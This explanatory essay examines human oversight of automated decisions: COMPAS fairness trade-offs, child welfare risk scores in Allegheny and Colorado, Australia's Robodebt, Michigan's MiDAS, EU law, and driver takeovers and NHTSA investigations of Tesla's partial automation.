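A risk score can meet one reasonable standard of equal treatment between two groups and fall far short of another. This became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 44.9% of Black people as higher-risk but only 23.5% of White people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. Both claims can be true, as the following invented example shows.

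| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Marked high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| Reoffend among those marked high-risk | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Marked low-risk | 250 | 750 |
| Reoffend among those marked low-risk | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Marked high-risk among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
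| Marked low-risk among those who do reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A judge can read a high-risk mark the same way for either group, because 60% of the people with that mark in each group reoffend. But someone who would not have reoffended is about four times as likely to get the mark if they belong to the first group.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. If a share f of the first group gets the high-risk mark, then 0.6f + 0.2(1 − f) must equal 0.5, the group's overall rate, so f is 75%. For the second group, the sum must equal 0.3, so f is 25%. Because many more people in the first group are marked, more of its harmless members are marked too.

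The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in 2017. Let p be a group's overall rate of reoffending, v the share of those marked high-risk who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders whom the score marks high-risk. Then

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, for the first group and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14%, for the second. If two groups have the same v but different p, they cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same s, unless the score never marks a harmless person as high-risk.

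A court could reduce the gap by requiring a higher score before it marks someone in the first group as high-risk. But it would then treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group, which many people would find unfair and may be unlawful. Getting rid of the score would not solve the problem, because the same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants by intuition, and nobody can see that judge's cut-off.

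Which inequality matters more depends on how the court uses the mark. If the mark leads to jail, the harmless people who are marked in the first group suffer greatly. If it leads to a text message about the court date, they lose almost nothing, and the court might worry more about the half of the second group's reoffenders who get no reminder.

The example also assumes that the rates of 50% and 30% are real. Courts usually know only about arrests, so if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference comes from policing. Equal figures for v would then hide an inequality. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the PSA does, solves neither problem, because a criminal record can reflect the same differences. In Dane County, the PSA's excess of unnecessary cash bail was particularly large for non-white arrestees.

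### Reasons to keep a human judge

Even if a score predicted better than the judges in some court, there would still be reasons to leave the decision with a judge, some stronger than others.

One reason to leave the decision to a judge is that prediction is only part of the task, as the treatment of young people in Virginia shows. A judge may also have to consider what punishment an offence deserves, or what will happen to a defendant's children. But a legislature can settle many such questions in advance. If Virginia wanted leniency for the young, it could have told the score's designers to leave age out or written an exception into the recommendations. Either change would reduce accuracy somewhat, but it would apply to every young person, including those whose judge was not inclined to be lenient. The argument for a judge is stronger where the competing aim depends on circumstances that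 no form records.

The court learns about those circumstances by hearing the defendant. Hearings can improve accuracy because a lawyer can raise the kinds of facts that the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city used, such as a defendant's mental health. Many people also think a person who may lose their liberty is owed a chance to answer first, whether or not the answer changes anything. The PSA needs no interview, and nothing a defendant says about their life can alter the score. Bail decisions often take only a few minutes, though.

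A judge can also give reasons. The PSA is fairly transparent, because the report to the court must show all nine facts, and a defendant can point out that one of them is wrong. COMPAS is much less transparent, with hundreds of inputs and an undisclosed formula. But even a complete list of points shows only how the score was calculated, not why a 5 justifies jail, which the defendant needs to know to dispute the decision on appeal. A judge can explain that, although the stated reason may not be the real one.

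Judges also answer for their decisions to higher courts and, in many states, to voters. Of the reasons for having a judge decide, this is probably the one that sharing the decision with an algorithm weakens most. If Albright is right, judges like recommendations partly because they then have less to answer for. Elections, however, made judges stricter but not more accurate.

The main reply to these objections is that judges who disagree with one another also violate equal treatment. A careful hearing does little for a defendant if the result depends on which judge holds it, as it often does in sentencing. *Judging Risk* describes litigation over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from the recommendations of the county's own pretrial staff as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the system violated the constitutional right to due process because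 judges' bail decisions were arbitrary in practice.

Giving judges risk scores doesn't necessarily make them more consistent. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites several studies in which some court officials used the scores in hearings more than others did. A defendant's treatment may then depend on both how severe the judge is and whether the judge trusts the algorithm.

Applying a rule consistently can mean treating people alike despite relevant differences. A defendant who missed court because of a hospital stay gets the same two points as one who fled. This is a good argument for letting judges override a score, but it doesn't justify most of the overrides that Angelova and colleagues studied, which did no better than chance. A court could limit overrides by asking the judge to name a fact that the score leaves out and explain why it matters in this case. A hospital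 stay would easily qualify, but an out-of-state address probably would not.

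## Supporting caseworkers in child protection and benefits

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline staff still make the decision, but they need a supervisor's approval to override a very high risk score and close a report about a family. Australia and Michigan removed caseworkers from many decisions about benefits, and together they wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people for repayments.

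### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

When a caller to the county's hotline alleges physical or sexual abuse of a child, state law requires an investigation. For other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, staff decide whether to investigate. These discretionary reports make up about 82% of the total, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

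The screener who takes the call can look the family up in county records, but these hold hundreds of items. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, condenses them into a number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version worked. It used records of child protection, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health for everyone connected with the report. One statistical model estimated the probability that the county would remove each child from home, and another estimated the probability of a new report about the child. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of cases at each score. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the household from either model.

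If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should send an investigator, although a supervisor could waive the investigation. Staff were free to decide whether to investigate all other discretionary reports.

Allegheny County replaced this version in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019). The American Civil Liberties Union's critique *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* explains that the newer tool predicts only removal within two years. Screeners see a number for mid-range scores and a "High Risk Protocol" label for the highest. A low score produces a "Low Risk Protocol" label if the household has no child under 7.

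Ho and Burke (2023) report in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that the family, its lawyers and the investigator who later visits are not allowed to know the score. This keeps the score from influencing the investigation, but it also prevents the family from disputing the score.

### Whether staff noticed wrong scores

During the tool's first months, a software fault wrongly showed some items in families' records as zero, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

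The staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but among families whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They had not followed it blindly either. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a high-risk family as when the mandatory label appeared.

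Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all families with that label. A software fault may have led to some of the investigations of wrongly labelled families.

If staff had shown automation bias, they would have treated all families with the same displayed score alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. People hired since then may rely on the score more. Most of the errors in the displayed scores were small. The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right.

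### Racial disparities with and without staff discretion

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with what the tool would have done alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with corrected data that the county sent later. The first three rows of the table give its results for discretionary reports. The last row follows from its counts of children at each risk level.

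| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory screen-ins | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the disparity in the tool's scores. In their version of the tool acting alone, more children are investigated than under the staff, which could by itself affect the disparity. But under the rule in the last row, far fewer children are investigated than under the staff, and the disparity is still larger. The disparity in the staff's own decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so they kept the tool from widening it but did not use the tool to narrow it much.

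The accuracy comparison was much less robust. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is better, and note that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

The county's main reply on race is an evaluation it commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University. They found that the racial gap in discretionary investigations shrank by 32% after the tool was introduced, but the change was not statistically significant. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues, who also studied the county's data, found a statistically significant reduction of 46%.

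These figures are compatible with the small change in the table because they measure something different. The Stanford evaluation covers a later period, including the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and compares Black and White children with similar risk scores and other characteristics. This is a sensible way to check whether staff treat similar cases alike. But if Black children have higher scores partly because of past over-reporting or over-policing, adjusting for the score removes part of the disparity that critics object to.

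The evaluation also shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Among investigated children in discretionary cases, the chance that the county opened a case fell by 20%. But it also fell by 18.4% in the abuse cases, where the law requires an investigation and the tool plays no part, so other changes in county policy probably explain most of the 20% fall.

In its own analysis of how the county presents the scores, the ACLU used data from 2010 to 2014 to estimate that the tool would label about 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Showing only the highest score in a household contributes to this gap and puts large families at a disadvantage. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a high score, a family with four children would have a 34% chance of the label. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real disadvantage is smaller. The ACLU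 found that other designs could reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. It says the county never responded to its request for comments on the analysis.

### The Colorado trial

None of these studies shows whether such a tool protects children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool by the same developers in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for a random half of families, and a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

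The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. The predicted chance was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The score did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a drop of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. All six fell, though none of the changes was individually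 significant at the 5% level.

The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed well. They did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. A high score mostly reflects a family's history, and 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The teams' notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together the family's past and prompted more discussion of what had changed.

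Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. Together with the trial's main result, this would amount to complementarity. But no family's case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so the estimate rests on statistical assumptions.

Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts of similar meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). Staff ignored scores in the middle of the range and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. If staff in the trial behaved similarly, a 21% fall in injuries is surprisingly large. The tool may have worked by redirecting attention, as Grimon and Mills believe, or chance may have exaggerated its benefit. The trial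 needs repeating, because another trial of a similar tool was too small to measure effects on children.

The evidence on race is weaker still. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. An earlier version of the study also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups. After correcting a statistical error, Grimon and Mills no longer find that reduction significant. Allegheny County's 2024 summary, which cites the earlier version to defend the tool, still marks the result as significant.

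### Other objections and the county's replies

Allegheny County's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. But the outcome in the data is removal, which the county and the courts decide. If they have removed children too readily from poor families, the tool will learn to rate poor families as dangerous. The commercial health algorithm that used spending as a measure of illness had the same kind of defect.

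In the Colorado data, children with higher scores also had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, and hospital records do not depend on social workers' decisions. Removal therefore seems to be a usable proxy for danger, though it could still be less accurate for particular groups.

The data are also lopsided because the county has records of people who use public mental health care or have been in its jail, but little about families who pay for private treatment. A stay in jail can count against a household indefinitely. Eubanks (2018), a political scientist who criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality*, responded after the county called key aspects of a published excerpt inaccurate.

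Ho and Burke report that lawyers from the US Justice Department looked into whether the tool discriminates against families with disabilities, because the tool has at times used data on disability benefits and psychiatric diagnoses. The county replied that such data help predict removal, that parents with disabilities may need extra support, and that it had sometimes removed these variables when updating the tool. It also stressed that hotline workers can always override the score. The county's first point does not answer the complaint, since such data would also help predict removal if the system treated disabled parents more harshly.

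The county also points to its long preparation, which included an independent ethical review and public meetings. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) objects that the county's process evaluation names service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as outside participants, but no families who had been investigated.

These choices matter beyond Pittsburgh. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a survey that found 26 American states had considered using predictive tools in child welfare.

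### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which made no predictions, compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with their income in tax records, and demanded repayment if the two seemed inconsistent. The comparison was flawed because benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office often had only a total for the year, which the scheme divided evenly among the fortnights.

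For example, a person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job, earn nothing for the rest of the year, and claim benefits only after the job ends. The annual total is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Under a simplified benefit rule, a person with no earnings gets $600 a fortnight, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

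| Half of the year | Real earnings per fortnight | Benefit correctly paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit implied by averaging | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | No claim made | $0 |
| Out of work | $0 | $600 | $1,000 | $150 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to $5,850, although the person reported everything truthfully and received the right amount. Averaging would cause no such error for someone who earned the same amount each fortnight. The people at risk were those with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. For people like the one in this example, the error always creates a debt, because averaging moves earnings into fortnights when they had none. In the terms of the error formula, the method had no noise and a large bias.

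Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw a discrepancy normally sought payslips or contacted the employer. Robodebt shifted this work to recipients, who were less able to do it. They got a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the averaged figure stood.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement the next year.

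Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected Robodebt's income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but most people did not appeal. Parents told the later inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

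That inquiry, a royal commission, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also criticised officials and ministers by name. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that it criticised Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, for failing to properly investigate the use of averaging when he was the responsible minister. The commission found what appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving the abuse of official power. A sealed chapter recommended that the authorities consider action against several people.

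### MiDAS

Michigan went further and automated accusations of fraud. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and in some cases it too spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud.

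Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two databases is poor evidence of it. Yet the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the disputed benefits, and could seize tax refunds and wages to collect the money.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, and about 44,000 were wrong. The error rate was 85% for the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% for the 22,589 in which an employee had some part. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

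The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that Michigan's employees caught some errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Their formal involvement in thousands of findings still did not make those findings reliable, because a 44% error rate is far too high for accusing people of fraud.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Because of results like Michigan's, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green distrusts laws that let governments use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

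Green argues first that people cannot check algorithms the way these policies expect. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations and training help little. Checking a prediction can also be harder than making one, and agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the people who are supposed to check it.

Green also argues that such a rule can do harm even if the overseers try their best. It reassures the public, so an agency can introduce an algorithm that nobody would accept without human oversight. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although police leaders had chosen a system that he himself said was nearly always wrong.

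Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to justify the algorithm itself, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both for public review. If an algorithm is too inaccurate to trust without frequent overrides, or leaves out something the decision requires, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

The Allegheny and Colorado studies are the best evidence against the first part of Green's argument. Green acknowledges the finding that screeners overrode many wrong scores, but treats it as an exception. The exception is instructive because the screeners had their own information and real authority to disagree. The Colorado trial also raises a problem for Green's remedy. That tool leaves out the current allegation, which every decision requires, so it would be unacceptable as the sole decision-maker. Under a strict reading of Green's test, the county should have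 altered or abandoned the tool, yet it seems to have helped because the social workers supplied the missing information.

The second part of the argument still holds despite these replies. Allegheny County does answer criticism of its scores by pointing to staff discretion, which proves little by itself. But the study of the software fault is much better evidence, because it shows what staff did when the score was wrong. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is also compatible with tools like Colorado's, since a county can first try one on some of its cases, as the Colorado county did.

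Agencies cannot show that reviewers are checking an algorithm's recommendations by counting overrides alone. A reviewer who rejects a third of recommendations at random looks independent but adds only noise. One who rarely disagrees may be approving recommendations without checking them, or the algorithm may be right. Reviewers need evidence that the algorithm did not use, or at least the original records, as well as enough time to examine the material and the power to change the result before it takes effect. Robodebt's appeals came too late to change results before they took effect, and its letters made recipients responsible for finding the evidence.

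### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

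The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave only general information and argued that it produced scores while the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender did not know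 how it was calculated and SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker.

After this judgment, a public body in the EU cannot assume that a score is only advice because an employee signs the decision. Whether the rule applies depends on how much the employee relies on the score, but the court did not say how strong that reliance must be. Allegheny's staff closed a third of the reports that carried a mandatory label, so a similar European agency might well fall outside the rule. The rule might cover an agency whose staff almost always followed the score.

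Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and whether to reclaim benefits already paid.

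As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to such systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover the simplest systems. The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26. A European Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to automated processing of any kind, could still cover it.

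## Keeping a driver ready to take over from partial automation

The driver of a partly automated car has to catch the machine's mistakes and may have only seconds to do it, while a child welfare screener who doubts a risk score can open the family's records and talk to a supervisor.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is hard. Engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

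People are poorly placed both to monitor a machine and to take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, so someone who has spent years monitoring may be rusty when the machine fails. Failures are also likely to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal. The more reliable the machine, the less practice its operator gets, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might need the most spending on training. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for failures, but someone who buys a partly automated car usually gets only a manual.

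Supervised automation could still be safer than ordinary driving, because a reliable car rarely needs the driver's help. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 km and the driver fails to respond one time in 1,000, causing one crash per million kilometres. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, so it needs help once every 10,000 km. If the driver, who now has less to do, fails to respond one time in 100, the crash rate stays the same. If the driver fails one time in 50, the crash rate doubles. Testing the car alone can't show which will happen.

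### A takeover, step by step

If a car is travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary lorry that its software has not detected, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, look at the right part of the road, and understand that the lorry is not moving and the car is not braking. The driver must then decide whether to brake or change lanes, which depends on what is in the next lane, and act. An alert helps mainly with noticing. At Level 2 there may be no alert, because the software cannot warn of a lorry it has not detected.

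Even the handover to the driver can go wrong. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), drivers in 111 of them seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

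Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's alert to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or looking at something else. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, where the takeovers were not urgent, the median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds.

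| Time before the driver acts | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 38 m | 90 m |
| 4.6 seconds | 64 m | 153 m |
| 6 seconds | 83 m | 200 m |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 333 m |
| 26 seconds | 361 m | 867 m |

Once the driver starts braking hard, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs roughly another 70 metres to stop on a dry road. Carmakers also have to plan for slow drivers, so they shouldn't design around the average response time. For Level 3 cars, a United Nations regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

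A driver who has touched the controls may still be driving badly. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those given five seconds made faster but generally worse decisions.

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to study how drivers decide whether to follow a car's advice. The car had a stated accuracy and suggested an action, such as avoiding a collision. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, they came close to the best choice, given the car's accuracy and the value people had put on each outcome in a survey. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving or braking, whatever the car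 suggested. This caution may be sensible in an emergency, but it means detailed advice is of little use to a driver who has two seconds to act.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and did not act

All these times apply only if the driver realises the car needs help. In a 2018 track experiment, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested whether drivers realise this. Participants supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid.

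Of 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, but still crashed. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The experiment shows that a person can watch the road without supervising the car, though the proportion who crash could be lower on a motorway, where drivers may worry more than on a test track.

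NHTSA's crash records fit this result. In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the crashes where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

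Unlike the experiment, the crash records often don't show whether the driver was looking at the hazard or at a phone. They also leave out drivers who took over in time to avoid a crash, so they can't show how often supervision works.

### Crash rates of BMW and Nissan cars

To find out whether partial automation makes driving safer, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared crash rates with and without it for two carmakers' systems. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, covering Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The analysis counted rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on motorways, and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

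Cars with partial automation also had features that act only in danger, such as automatic emergency braking, so Cicchino compared these cars with ones that had those features but no partial automation.

| Crashes, compared with emergency features alone | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | −26% | −43% |
| Nissan, lane departure | −25% | −31% |
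| BMW, lane departure | −11%, not significant | No significant difference |

The Nissan figures for motorways look encouraging, although both are of borderline statistical significance. But if the system were preventing crashes, the benefit should have been largest on motorways and small or absent on slow local roads. Drivers rarely use partial automation on those roads, and below 37 mph Nissan's steering works only when the car is following another vehicle. The abuse reports in Allegheny County provided a similar check, because the screening tool played no part in them.

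Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest after dark. IIHS (2024) also reports that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages. People who pay extra for partial automation may also drive more carefully.

The study does not rule out a benefit from the systems. Cicchino did not know when drivers had switched them on, and could not separate motorway miles from other miles. If owners of equipped cars did more of their driving on motorways, the calculation would understate the benefit there and overstate it on slow roads. The systems were also early designs.

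Cicchino's review also covers a study of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways, and two analyses of insurance claims, which found no extra benefit from the Nissan and BMW systems. The possible benefit is also limited because only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstate highways, and emergency features already prevent some crashes of these kinds.

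### The US record on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Most newer crash evidence is about Tesla and comes from investigations and the company's own statistics. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise them.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It found that Tesla was an industry outlier, with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and few limits on where they could use Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers. Tesla conceded in its filing that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

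In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and criticizes part of the remedy as optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The next month, investigators wrote that they could find no difference between the driver warnings before and after the update, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

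In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility. Tesla relies only on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can impair. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars.

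In October 2025 the agency opened a third investigation, into traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using FSD. It covered nearly 2.9 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Accardi's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*. When NHTSA later demanded detailed answers from Tesla by 19 January 2026, it knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from the company and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens*.

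These three investigations were still active in late May 2026, when Reuters (2026) counted four in total. NHTSA had closed one about a feature that moves a parked Tesla by remote control. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the feature had caused only low-speed incidents and that the agency considered Tesla's software changes sufficient.

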